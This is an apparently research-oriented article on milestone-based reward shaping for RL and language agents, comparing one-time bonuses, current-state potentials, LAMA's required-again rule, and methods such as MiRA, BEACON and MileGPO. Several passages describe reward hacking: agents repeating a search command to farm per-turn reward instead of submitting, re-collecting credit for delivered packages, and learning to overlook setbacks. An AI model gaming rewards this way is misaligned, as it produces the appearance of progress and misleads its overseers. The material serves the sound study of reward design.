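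Pleines and colleagues, who included Whidden, later used a softer level reward. Each level is worth 0.5 until the party's combined level reaches 22, and 0.125 after that. They do not state whether the agent receives this reward for each change or only for a new maximum. If a drop counts against the agent, depositing a level-8 creature loses the agent 4 points when the combined level falls from 22 to 14, which is still as much as it earns for two events, but only 1 point when the level falls from 30 to 22.

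The level reward may have been unnecessary. Agents without it completed an average of 4.6 of the seven tracked milestones, compared with 4.2 for agents with it, though this difference is small next to the variation between runs. The strongest creatures in both groups reached almost the same level, so the agents clearly didn't need a separate reward for strength to build strong creatures. Pleines and colleagues suggest that agents without the level reward concentrated more on events, most of which are battles that raise levels anyway.

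## Deciding whether a lost milestone should count as lost

A current-state score penalizes harmless losses, such as storing a creature in *Pokémon Red*, as well as real ones. To penalize only real losses, a designer has to know how each loss affects the agent's chances of finishing the task.

### What a loss takes away

The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, the return an agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible from then on. With Φ = V*, the penalty for losing a milestone equals the resulting drop in the agent's expected return.

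Take the detour run, and suppose that the upgrade tool works only on a program that builds. Every action succeeds, and the agent ends the episode with a closing message that brings the reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Milestones true | Actions left | V* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6.56 |
| A (the program builds) | 4 | 7.29 |
| B only (the library is upgraded) | 3 | 8.10 |
| A and B | 2 | 9.00 |
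| A, B and C (the feature runs) | 1 | 10.00 |

The value rises from 7.29 to 8.10 when the upgrade breaks the build, because the agent is one action closer to the end. It also rises during the retreat in *Sonic*, which takes the player farther from the exit on the map but reduces the time left to reach it. Restoring the old configuration file lowers the value from 9.00 to 6.56. The shaping formula gives that action 0.9 × 6.56 − 9 = −3.10, while every action on the shortest route gets 0 once the task's own reward is included.

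Suppose the agent makes a backup, restores the project from it after a mistake, and then deletes it. If nothing else can go wrong, the remaining work is the same, so the only loss is the time spent deleting the backup. If the agent might need to restore the project again, the backup still has value. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time with the backup and 80% without it, deleting it reduces the expected reward by 1.5.

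Nobody knows V* for a long task in advance, since the main purpose of training is to find it. Research on automated planning offers a cruder rule that needs much less information.

### The required-again rule

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, using a formal description of what each action needs and changes. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes one that won the main track for good but not necessarily optimal plans at a 2008 international competition. LAMA estimates the distance to the goal partly by counting landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan.

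*Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent must fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a lock at the other. The agent can also drop the key. "The agent has the key" is a landmark because the agent can't open the lock without the key.

LAMA accepts a landmark when it is true and the planner has already accepted every landmark that should come before it. The landmark then stays accepted. It counts as required again if it is false now and meets at least one of two conditions:

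- it is part of the goal, or
- it must be true directly before some landmark that LAMA has not yet accepted.

An agent that drops the key on the way to the lock will need it again, so the second condition applies. After the lock is open, neither condition applies and the agent can drop the key freely.

LAMA estimates the remaining distance as the number of landmarks it has not accepted plus the number required again. Subtracting this estimate from the total number of landmarks gives a potential that rises with progress. This potential depends on the history because the current state doesn't show which landmarks LAMA has accepted, so computing it requires the same kind of memory as the achieved set. The proof for potentials over histories covers it if the designer sets it to zero at the end of the episode.

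To apply it to the detour run, suppose the upgrade tool also needs a backup. This adds a milestone K, "a backup exists", which the final check does not cover. The table uses γ = 1 and leaves out the refund.

| What the agent does | True afterwards | One-time bonus | Current-state difference | Required-again difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the build | A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Makes a backup | A, K | +1 | +1 | +1 |
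| Upgrades the library, which breaks the build | B, K | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the backup | B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Rewrites the outdated calls | A, B | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Adds the feature | A, B, C | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The required-again potential falls when the build breaks, because the goal includes a working build, but not when the agent deletes the backup after the upgrade. If the agent deleted the backup before the upgrade, it would lose 1, because the tool would still need the backup. This potential differs from the plain count of true milestones only for intermediate milestones, so the two are the same in the original example, where A, B and C all belong to the goal.

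It also gives the upgrade 0, although V* rises at that step. This happens because the starting count includes the first repair of the build but not the second. Richter and Westphal mention earlier work by Porteous and Cresswell that identifies landmarks a plan has to reach several times, which LAMA does not identify. A designer who knows that every successful run must get the program building twice can count A twice from the start, and the upgrade then earns +1.

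### Milestones reached too early

The first repair is necessary only if the upgrade tool needs a working build. If the tool also works on a broken program, the agent would do better to upgrade first and repair the build once. Similarly, if reaching landmark A would destroy landmark B and the agent needs B afterwards, the LAMA planner puts A first so that the agent doesn't have to reach B twice. Richter and Westphal call this a reasonable ordering.

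Under this ordering, LAMA does not accept the first repair, so that repair earns nothing. The upgrade, the second repair and the new feature earn 1 each. This is fair if the upgrade makes the first repair useless, but too harsh if most of the repaired code survives, because a landmark only records whether a condition is true. It does not count work that remains useful after the condition becomes false.

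The Sussman anomaly, a classic puzzle, shows why the order matters. A blue block stands on a red one, and a green block stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with red on green and green on blue. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

An agent that starts with "red on green" has to take red off again before it can move green. If it starts with "green on blue" instead, it achieves that subgoal in one move, but blue is still on red, so it has to take green off again to free red. The shortest plan takes three moves, the first of which achieves neither subgoal: blue to the table, green onto blue, red onto green.

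Putting green on blue immediately earns 1 under both the one-time bonus and the current-state count, but it raises the number of moves left from three to four. If the finished tower is worth 10 and γ = 0.9, V* falls from 8.10 to 7.29, so undoing the move is progress. The current-state count penalizes the agent for undoing it, while the one-time bonus does not.

LAMA's rules handle this case correctly. The agent must free red before it can finish the tower, and nothing can be on blue when the agent moves it off red. Putting green on blue too early therefore makes "nothing is on blue" required again, which subtracts 1. The planner doesn't offset this loss by accepting "green on blue", because red is not free yet. Each move of the shortest plan earns 1.

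In the 1980s, Richard Korf called a set of subgoals serializable if an agent can reach them in some order without undoing any it has already reached. The tower's subgoals are serializable once "nothing is on red" is added as the first. The subgoals of a Rubik's Cube are not serializable if each one is to put another piece in its place, because at some point the agent can place the next piece only by disturbing pieces that are already right.

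On such a task, every potential that counts correct pieces falls at some point before the solution. The required-again rule doesn't help, because every piece belongs to the goal. Korf's programs learned fixed sequences of moves that disturb solved pieces and put them back by the end. A designer can use this idea by measuring the potential only when such a sequence is complete. For a coding agent, that might mean running the checks only when it commits its changes, so that a build it breaks and repairs between two commits incurs no penalty. However, a real loss between commits then becomes harder to trace to one command.

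### Where the rule falls short

If the agent in the run with the backup restores the old configuration file after deleting the backup, A and B both become false and required again, for a charge of 2. The agent also needs a new backup to repeat the upgrade, but LAMA's rule does not count it. The rule's second condition applies only to landmarks that the planner has never accepted, and the planner has already accepted B. The orderings LAMA finds guarantee only what must be true before B becomes true for the *first* time. A designer who knows that the tool always needs a backup can extend the condition to landmarks that are required again.

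The rule also doesn't account for a backup's value as insurance. LAMA plans as if actions always work as described, so a backup that the agent needs only after an accident is not a landmark.

Another difficulty arises when two milestones become true together. If the agent upgrades the library and rewrites the calls in one action, LAMA accepts the upgrade at once but the build only at the next step, because of the reasonable ordering between them. Richter and Westphal acknowledge that a plan can therefore reach the goal while some landmarks still count as missing, and LAMA tests for the goal separately. In reinforcement learning, the refund at the end removes the difference in total shaping reward between successes that end with different landmarks accepted.

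The planning results give modest support for counting landmarks. On the competition's 270 tasks, each worth up to 1 point for matching the best known plan, LAMA scored 227 and the same planner without landmarks scored 201. Landmarks did not work well alone, so LAMA combines them with another estimate of distance. The comparison covers landmark counting as a whole, so it provides little evidence about the required-again rule. A planner can also abandon a bad path and try another, which a learning agent usually can't do mid-episode.

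### Landmarks that an agent can collect again

Some tasks repeat the same steps, so the agent has to reach the same kind of milestone many times. In *Revisiting Landmarks*, Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt (2025) learn such landmarks from solved examples. In their delivery task, a truck must reach a package, pick it up, drive to the target and drop it there. These four landmarks then repeat for the next package.

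Crediting landmarks again each time they are reached creates a loophole. After a delivery, the truck is next to the package it just dropped, so "the truck is at a package" is already true. Hanou and colleagues therefore let the planner accept only one landmark per state. But the truck could still drive one cell away, come back, pick up the delivered package and drop it again, earning credit for the same landmarks without delivering anything new.

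They close most of this loophole by letting the cycle start again only if more packages are at their targets than at the last delivery. They acknowledge that the truck can still pick up a delivered package and get credit for it, which makes a state further from the goal look closer.

The required-again rule would penalize that pickup, because "this package is at its target" is part of the goal. A count of delivered packages would also penalize it, giving −1 for picking the package up and +1 for putting it back. However, the count would not reward the steps that lead to a delivery. A designer who wants both the penalty and rewards for those steps can add landmarks for each undelivered package and stop counting them when the package arrives.

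### The same distinction in a reward machine

A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the steps of a task. Each state represents a stage of the task, and the machine moves between stages when certain facts become true. The designer explicitly decides whether a lost milestone counts as lost by including or omitting a transition back to an earlier stage.

| What the task requires | Transitions forward | Transitions back |
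|---|---|---|
| The program has built at some time | "not yet" to "done" when it builds | None |
| The program builds at the end | "broken" to "working" when it builds | "working" to "broken" when it breaks |
| A backup exists until the upgrade | "no backup" to "ready" when the agent makes one; "ready" to "upgraded" after the upgrade | "ready" to "no backup" if the agent deletes it |

The designer then gives each stage a potential, for example 0, 1 and 2 in the last row. Deleting the backup lowers the potential by 1 in the stage "ready" and doesn't change it in the stage "upgraded". If the upgrade itself must last until the end, the machine needs two more transitions out of "upgraded" for when the agent reverses it. One leads to "ready" if the backup still exists, and the other leads to "no backup" if it doesn't. The second transition penalizes the missing backup, which LAMA's rule doesn't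 take into account.

*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* describes a robot version. Detectors output facts such as "red in hand" and "red on table", and a lookup table turns each combination into a numbered stage for the machine. Because these facts describe the present, the machine can go back a stage if a block falls out of its place, provided the designer has included that transition.

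Running a separate small machine for each milestone avoids the need for a stage for every combination of milestones.

### Crafter: lasting achievements and health that comes and goes

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified survival game modelled on Minecraft. Its reward combines the two schemes. The agent gets +1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered.

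The one-time bonus suits the achievements because Hafner measures success by whether the agent has unlocked an achievement at least once. Collecting wood still counts after the agent uses up the wood to build a table. A current-state reward for the wood in the inventory would penalize the agent for building the table, even though it collected the wood for that purpose.

In Crafter, the agent often has to collect wood and other materials several times before it can make more advanced tools, but it gets no reward for the repeats. Under the required-again rule, "has wood" would count again whenever the agent runs out before making a wooden tool it still needs. A potential based on this rule could help an agent that has trouble connecting the second batch of wood with the later tool, and a refund would keep the potential from changing the goal.

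Health is different because the agent needs it throughout the episode, which ends when health reaches zero. Penalizing lost health points also removes the loophole that the *Pokémon Red* agents got stuck in.

But the 0.1 penalty for losing a health point doesn't match how much the agent loses. Dropping from nine health points to eight usually matters little, because health regenerates. Losing the last point ends the episode, so the agent can't unlock any more achievements. Human experts reach an average return of 14.3, so an early death might mean missing more than ten achievements, yet the penalty for losing the last health point is the same as for the first. Hafner adds no separate penalty for dying. One advantage of the small penalty is that health can't outweigh an achievement in the total, because all nine points together are worth 0.9, less than a single achievement.

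What counts as a loss also depends on the designer's goal. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained one expert agent for survival and another for gathering, with different reward functions, to produce recordings for other agents to learn from. A lost health point matters more for survival than for gathering.

### Franka Kitchen: a final arrangement with one-time credit

*Relay Policy Learning* (2019) introduced Franka Kitchen, in which a simulated robot arm has to bring a kitchen into a desired arrangement. For example, the microwave and a sliding cabinet should be open, the kettle on the right burner and the light on. The goal includes all of these conditions, so if the arm knocks the microwave shut while moving the kettle, it has to open the microwave again. A reward that follows the goal should therefore penalize closing the microwave.

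The usual Franka Kitchen reward doesn't count a lost milestone as lost. According to the Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen* documentation, the reward at each step is the number of tasks the robot completes in that step, and by default the software removes completed tasks from the list of remaining tasks. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) describes a version with four tasks that pays once for each, for a maximum return of 4. A robot that opens the microwave, shuts it by accident and then completes the other three tasks would still get the full 4.

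The episode also ends by default when the robot has completed all the tasks. If a task still counts as completed after it has been undone, the episode can end with the microwave shut. A designer who cares about the final arrangement should therefore change the partial credit and also check that all the conditions hold together in the last state.

The documentation describes the removal setting as a change to the list the software returns and doesn't explain how it affects the reward. Farama Foundation's *partial v2*, a dataset for the same kitchen, turns off both the removal of completed tasks and the early ending. If the software then counts every task whose condition is true, the agent earns 1 for every step the microwave is open. Such a reward penalizes losing progress, but it isn't a potential difference, and the agent would earn 200 for a task that stays complete for the last 200 steps.

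Turning off only the removal would also be dangerous. A robot with three tasks done and 100 steps left could collect 300 by leaving the fourth undone, whereas completing it would end the episode and bring only 4 more. Turning off the early ending as well avoids this.

*OGPO* (2026) uses another version, with a base reward of −7, +1 for each completed task and extra reward for the last one, which brings the reward to 0. The extra reward gives more weight to completing all the tasks. A microwave that closes again lowers the reward only if the software recomputes the count from the current state instead of keeping a record of past completions.

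### When the designer doesn't know what is required again

One objection is that designers rarely know which milestones the agent will need again. Richter and Westphal note that even with a complete formal description of a task, deciding whether a fact is a landmark, or whether one landmark must precede another, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and no known method solves them all in a reasonable time. For a coding agent that can run any command, there is usually no formal description at all.

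However, the designer needs very little knowledge to apply half of the rule. Any milestone that the final check tests must be achieved again if it is false, and the designer has to write the final check anyway. In the coding example, this covers A, B and C, so the designer has to use judgement only for the backup.

LAMA finds many of the remaining dependencies by working backwards from the goal. If every action that could first achieve a landmark needs the same condition, that condition is also a landmark. The method misses some landmarks, but it runs quickly and a designer can imitate it by hand. For each intermediate milestone, the designer asks which later step needs it to be true when that step runs. The upgrade tool needs the backup, but nothing needs it after the upgrade.

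When no one can list the actions, examples can be used instead. Hanou and colleagues gave their method five small solved problems for each kind of task. It typically found the landmarks in about a minute, although in some settings it found none within an hour. However, a step shared by all the examples may be there out of habit and not be necessary. If every example run makes a backup, the backup will look necessary even when the upgrade works without one.

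A language model can also propose the structure. *RDA* (2026) gives the model the task instruction, a picture and the environment's code, including the success condition. The model splits the task into subtasks and then writes the reward function. Designers could use the same prompt to ask whether later steps depend on each subtask and whether its result must still hold at the end. They would need to check the answers, but checking a short list of dependencies is easier than writing one.

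If the software can save and reload the environment, a designer can directly estimate how much losing a milestone lowers the agent's chance of success. The agent makes many attempts from a copy saved just before the loss and many from a copy saved just after, and the difference in success rates is the estimate. One hundred attempts from each copy are too few to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 70%, since the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. With 400 from each, it falls to about 3. The estimate also depends on the agent's current skill. If the agent hasn't yet learned to repair builds, every broken build will look unrecoverable.

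If the designer cancels the remaining potential at the end, mistakes in classifying milestones can only slow learning. Penalizing a harmless loss makes the agent reluctant to delete a backup it no longer needs, which usually leaves some clutter. If a harmful loss isn't penalized, the agent has to learn from the final result that breaking the build was a mistake. Penalizing a harmless loss is the more serious mistake when the agent can't reach the goal without that loss, as with the upgrade.

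## Which scheme recent language-agent training methods use

Researchers who train language agents with milestones rarely say whether an agent should lose credit for a milestone it reaches and then loses. Whether it does depends on how they compute the credit, and the reward formula alone can be misleading.

### MiRA: a potential learned from successful runs

At Google DeepMind, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained web-browsing agents with a method called MiRA. At each step, the agent receives the task's own reward r plus a shaping reward:

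r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

P is a neural network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far the task has come, and α sets the weight of the shaping. Because s contains all the agent's earlier actions as well as the current web page, P is a potential over histories, even though the formula looks like a current-state potential difference.

P learns from labels that measure progress through a task's milestones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, writes a list of milestones for each task, and a checker records when a run reaches each one. The label at each step is the share of milestones reached so far, interpolated linearly between milestones. In the researchers' example, a successful nine-step run reaches its three milestones at steps 2, 4 and 6. The label rises by 1/6 on each of the first four steps, then by 1/15 on each of the last five because MiRA spreads the last milestone's credit to the end of the run.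 Milestones stay counted once reached, so the label never falls, even on a step that undoes one.

The network can still learn a small penalty for losing a milestone, because its predictions average over many runs. Suppose the first of three milestones is logging in, which happens at step 2, and runs usually reach the second at step 6. The label at step 4 is then usually 0.50. If the agent accidentally logs out at step 5 and doesn't reach the second milestone until step 12, the label at step 5 is only 0.43. A network trained on many runs of both kinds could therefore predict about 0.50 before the logout and 0.43 after it. This penalty of 0.07 reflects the delay, whereas scoring by the fraction of milestones currently true would subtract 0.33.

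Fatal losses are harder for P to learn. The researchers collected some failed runs but say the shaping signal comes only from runs that eventually succeeded. If so, P's training data contains no mistake like the one in the careless run, where the agent undoes its work and stops.

A second network, trained on both failures and successes, covers part of this gap by estimating the chance of success, V. The credit for an action includes γV(s′) − V(s), so the agent can still be penalized for a mistake that usually leads to failure. V is trained only on final outcomes, so it does not adjust to cancel the shaping reward, which continues to influence the agent throughout training.

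MiRA also does not take back the shaping credit at the end of a run, so a failed run keeps the credit for whatever progress P assigns to its last state. The researchers argue that the shaping does not bias the agent away from finishing the task, but the theorem on potential differences does not guarantee this unless the credit is taken back. They acknowledge that practical methods like theirs relax the theorem's conditions.

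MiRA raised the success rate of the open model Gemma3-12B from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites such as a forum, a shop and a code-hosting service. Imitating demonstrations had already brought the rate to 30.9%. Without its milestone-based potential, MiRA reached about 35%, so the potential accounts for roughly 8 of the 36.6 points gained. Replacing the formula for updating the policy with another standard one lowered the success rate more, by about 10 points.

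The agent got stuck repeating itself in about 33% of runs after imitation, about 25% with WebRL (an earlier method without milestone rewards), and 21% with MiRA. More runs ended with the agent wrongly declaring that it had finished, but this happened with all the trained agents.

The milestones were imperfect. Of the runs that reached every milestone, 79% succeeded, and 40% of all successful runs skipped at least one. Some of the failures may have involved lost progress, but a run can also reach every milestone and then give the wrong answer.

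### BEACON: credit for the actions before a milestone

Wang, Yan and colleagues, who had measured how much worse GRPO does on long ALFWorld tasks, designed BEACON to fix this. It cuts each attempt into segments that end at a milestone. An action k steps before the milestone receives

R × γᵏ

with γ = 0.95, where R is the reward for a milestone. Actions after the last milestone receive nothing. BEACON then subtracts the average reward per step that attempts at the same task received in their segment with the same number. It adds the result to the usual GRPO score for the whole attempt.

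The milestone detector looks at one step at a time, using the state before, the action and the state after. In ALFWorld, it searches the environment's replies for events such as picking up an object. As defined, it would count two milestones if the agent picked up a pan, dropped it and picked it up again. The drop would earn 0.95R and the second pickup R. The paper gives no rule against repeats and subtracts nothing for a loss. As described, then, BEACON uses neither scheme, because it rewards every gain, as the reward for riding towards the goal did in the bicycle experiment.

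Subtracting the average doesn't always remove the incentive. Suppose seven other attempts each took six steps over the segment with the same number. The group average is then about 0.89R, so the drop still scores 0.06R above that average. If the attempt fails, its low overall score lowers the credit for the drop, but it lowers the credit for every other action in the attempt equally.

A loss lowers the segment credit only by delaying the next milestone. This can work well, as in one successful attempt that included an unnecessary side trip, where GRPO gave every action a score of +7.50 but BEACON gave the side trip −1.10. A loss after the last milestone delays nothing, so it doesn't lower the segment credit. In the careless run, restoring the old configuration file would get no segment credit, positive or negative.

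BEACON's design relies on the assumption that how an agent reached a milestone hardly matters afterward. This is true of any single state that records everything relevant, but BEACON compares all attempts that have reached the same number of milestones, and these can be in very different states. Suppose one attempt upgrades the library in two actions and breaks the build, while another takes six actions and keeps the build working. The average reward per step is 0.93R. The first action of the quick route gets +0.02R and that of the careful route gets −0.16R, even if repairing the build later takes twenty more actions.

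Wang, Yan and colleagues note that the assumption is only approximate when resources or time carry over from one segment to the next, and they rely on the score for the whole attempt to keep training aligned with the task. Without that score, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, far below GRPO's 72.8%. They explain that segment credit alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure. Repeated milestones or the lack of credit for actions after the last milestone could also have lowered success, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. On WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, the same change reduced success only from 75.6% to 67.9%. Reaching a milestone there usually brings the agent closer to the right purchase.

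With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BEACON succeeded on 92.9% of long ALFWorld tasks, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. GiGPO, which also compares actions that different attempts took in the same state, reached 79.5%. For every method, the long-task figure is identical to the figure for the task type that involves two objects. The researchers evaluated on 128 samples across six task types, so this type probably had only about twenty samples, and one attempt would change the result by about 5 points. They also trained with a single random seed. The 39-point gap over GRPO is too large to attribute to the small sample, but the lead over GiGPO is less certain.

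Longer training may narrow that lead. In the BEACON paper's experiments, after 150 updates, the success rate across all ALFWorld tasks was 86.1% for GiGPO and 91.4% for BEACON. In Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), *MileGPO*, GiGPO trained for 300 updates and reached 92.1% on tasks like those in training. Agents in the MileGPO paper could take 50 steps per attempt, compared with 30 in the BEACON paper, so the figures are not directly comparable.

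### MileGPO: milestones, traps and free retreats

MileGPO derives milestones from the agent's own attempts, so a designer doesn't have to list them. The agent attempts a task eight times, and the software merges the attempts into a graph of the observations the agent encountered. States on successful attempts become candidate milestones, and they score higher if attempts that pass through them succeed unusually often. States that appear repeatedly, but only in failed attempts, become traps.

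Each state then gets two potentials. The milestone potential Φ⁺ is the highest value of a milestone's score multiplied by 0.2 for each step of distance, and the trap potential Φ⁻ works the same way. With the published settings, the extra credit for a step is

2.5 × [max(Φ⁺(s′) − Φ⁺(s), 0) − 0.25 × max(Φ⁻(s′) − Φ⁻(s), 0)]

The agent gets credit for moving towards a milestone and a penalty for moving towards a trap, but moving away from either has no effect on its reward. The potentials depend only on the current observation, not on what the agent has already achieved in the episode. This is the same rule that gave the robot a net reward for its trip into a dead end. An agent that steps onto a milestone with a score of 1 from a neighbouring state gets a credit of 2, and gets it again if it steps off and returns. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule lacks the guarantee of potential-based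 shaping.

MileGPO's training method limits the damage. It compares actions from the same state by their immediate credit, without adding credit from later steps, so an action that steps off a milestone gets no share of the reward for returning. MileGPO also adds the milestone credit to a reward from an earlier method, GraphGPO. That reward equals 10 × 0.2ᵈ, where d is the distance from the new state to a successful end. If a milestone is three steps from the end, moving forward earns 0.4 and moving back earns 0.016. When no attempt has found a way from the new state to success, the reward is 0.

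GraphGPO's reward discourages lost progress if the observation shows the loss, even though the milestone term is unaffected by it. If an agent sees the same folder listing whether or not the program builds, the two situations are the same state in the graph.

On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, MileGPO succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for GraphGPO. On WebShop, MileGPO succeeded 78.6% of the time and GraphGPO 74.8%. Each figure comes from one training run that the researchers tested three times, so the reported spread doesn't include variation between training runs. That variation could matter here because the original GraphGPO paper reports 78.7% on WebShop, about the same as MileGPO's result.

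### Gated rewards: partial credit that depends on the outcome

*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) cancels an attempt's partial credit if its outcome is too poor. The agents fixed bugs in real software projects. Each turn earned up to 0.4, based on whether the action was correctly formatted, whether the tool call ran and which tool the agent chose. The outcome was worth 10 if the fix passed the tests, 0 if it failed them, −1 if the agent submitted no changes and −2 if it never submitted.

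These small rewards are for good form, so they can't be lost later, but when such partial credit is generous, adding it directly to the outcome reward can favor using up turns over submitting a faulty repair. An agent that used all 15 turns without submitting could collect 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while one that submitted a faulty repair on the fifth turn would get only 2. Over 100 training updates, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4%, as agents learned to run the same search command until their turns ran out.

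With the gate, an attempt keeps its partial credit only if the agent submits some change to the project. The published formula would also cancel the credit for a faulty repair, but the researchers' description and tests imply that the gate doesn't. Stalling then earns −2. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 updates, and the share of attempts that changed the project peaked at 23.8%, up from 19.6%. But the share of faults the agent fixed stayed at 0.2%. With the gate, the agent learned to submit its work, but its 3-billion-parameter model remained too weak to solve the problems.

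After 100 updates, the submission rate had fallen to 80.6%. The agent still earned reward for each extra turn before it submitted, so it could gain reward by delaying, at the risk of running out of turns. This may explain the drop, but Sun and colleagues do not test it.

First-achievement bonuses would combine well with a gate that grants them only when the run succeeds. In the worked example, the straight and detour runs would each get 13, and the careless and loop runs 0. If every success must reach the same milestones, the bonuses add the same amount to each success and can't make a reckless shortcut attractive. But all failures would score 0 again, so the milestones would no longer help an agent that hasn't yet succeeded. Sun and colleagues found that a gate requiring a successful repair improved submissions more slowly than one requiring only a submission. With no gate on the outcome,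 submissions fell to zero.

### Methods that charge for lost milestones

Several recent methods subtract credit when the agent loses progress. They differ in how they measure progress and whether they credit each action separately.

ViStep-RL, the method for agents that inspect images and keep notes, gives a step the reward

Φ(after) − Φ(before) − e/n

where n is the number of milestones and e is 1 if the action was invalid or gave a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The potential falls when a finding loses its supporting evidence. One part of it can't fall, however. To reward searches quickly, Chen and colleagues give credit for each required note that a search has returned at any time in the episode. A search that has returned every required note keeps full credit even if that evidence later becomes invalid. ViStep-RL thus uses one-time credit for searches and current-state credit for everything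 else. It completed 60.0% of tasks, compared with 48.5% for ordinary GRPO and 46.5% for the fine-tuned model from which both started.

Hu and colleagues use the change in a score of the agent's workspace, but their training method adds the changes up before assigning credit. The total for an attempt is

1 if it succeeds + 0.25 × Φ(final workspace)

Lost progress lowers this total only if it is not regained by the end. The reward and the researchers' new training tasks together raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter model by 150% over the untrained base model on part of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. This comparison does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the tasks.

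*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a method for reasoning problems made up of smaller ones. The method scores the text so far by how well it matches a reference solution, and rewards each segment of text with the change in score. Failed attempts keep their partial credit at the end. Whether a mistake lowers the score depends on the matching rule, because a correct step remains in the text even if the model later contradicts it.

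*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes a reward of β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ), where p is the agent's hindsight estimate of its own progress. The agent can lose reward when it recognizes a setback, so it may learn to overlook setbacks. Another reward encourages these estimates to agree with the ones the agent made during the task, but since both come from the same agent, they can agree and still be wrong.

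### What the comparisons attribute to milestones

The clearest evidence that milestones help comes from experiments that remove them or simplify how credit is assigned for them. The table shows success rates for BEACON and MileGPO. In BEACON's simple version, only the action that reaches a milestone gets milestone credit. In MileGPO's simple version, all milestones have equal weight, and so do all traps.

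| Method and test | No milestones | Simple version | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 81.2% | 91.4% |
| BEACON, WebShop | 56.8% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| MileGPO, unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks | 91.5% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| MileGPO, WebShop | 74.8% | 73.8% | 78.6% |

In BEACON, milestones from a reliable checker help even in the simple version, and sharing the credit with the actions that lead up to them adds a similar or larger gain. Using real milestones also matters. Splitting attempts at random points instead gave 74.2% on ALFWorld, hardly better than GRPO, while ignoring half of the real milestones still gave 82.8%. But sharing the credit equally among all the actions in a segment gave only 71.8%, slightly worse than having no milestones.

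MileGPO starts from a stronger baseline that already rewards states close to a successful end. Adding its inferred milestones with equal weights lowers success slightly. Weighting them by how reliably they lead to success is alone enough to beat the baseline on WebShop, with 77.2% success. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, this weighting gives 90.9%, and the agent beats the baseline only when the software also checks that the milestones mark real progress. The check is needed because a state can appear in many successful attempts just because every attempt passes through it.

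Much of the benefit probably comes from giving failed attempts different rewards, which either scheme can do. Hu and colleagues calculate that if a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, all the attempts fail in 66% of its groups of eight. These groups give GRPO no training signal when only success earns reward.

None of these experiments directly compares a first-achievement bonus with a current-state potential difference. That would require training the same agent twice with the same milestones, once with a penalty for lost progress and once without. BEACON and MileGPO compare ways of assigning credit, none of which subtracts milestone credit when progress is lost. MiRA compares training with its potential to training without a potential.

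Chen and colleagues come closest to comparing the two schemes. On 500 tasks, rewarding changes in the potential led to a completion rate 3.2 points higher than rewarding the potential itself at every step. But both rewards respond to losses, since the per-step reward for a milestone stops when the milestone becomes false. They differ mainly in that the per-step reward continues for milestones the agent already holds, which a first-achievement bonus doesn't do. The result is therefore evidence against rewarding the same progress repeatedly, but little evidence about whether to penalize losing it.

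### Benchmarks that score the best moment or the last one

A comparison of the two schemes would also need a measure that reflects lost progress, and some common measures don't. *AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark for language agents, reports a progress rate alongside the success rate. People label the subgoals for each task, software checks what fraction of them the current state meets, and the progress rate is the highest fraction so far. Under this rule, the careless run would score 67% because A and B were once true together, and the loop run would score 33%. Scoring only the final state would give both runs 0%.

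The best-progress measure is useful for measuring how far an agent can get. As a measure of finished work, it favours agents trained with first-achievement bonuses, because neither the measure nor their training penalises lost progress. AgentBoard's success rate also would not distinguish a failed run that preserved most of its work from one that destroyed it.

Some benchmarks combine the two approaches. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which tests agents in conversation with a user, measures progress at the final turn of each attempt and then takes the best of several attempts. Progress lost during an attempt therefore doesn't count, but taking the best attempt can hide several destructive ones. Part of the score also works like a first-achievement bonus. A language model judges the attempt against a list of statements, some of which concern the tools the agent used. A statement such as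 "the agent booked the flight" remains true after the agent cancels the booking, unlike a statement about the current state, such as "the user has a booked flight".

Reporting the best and final scores for each attempt would show how much progress the agent lost. The careless run would have a best score of 67% and a final score of 0%, while the detour run would have 100% for both.
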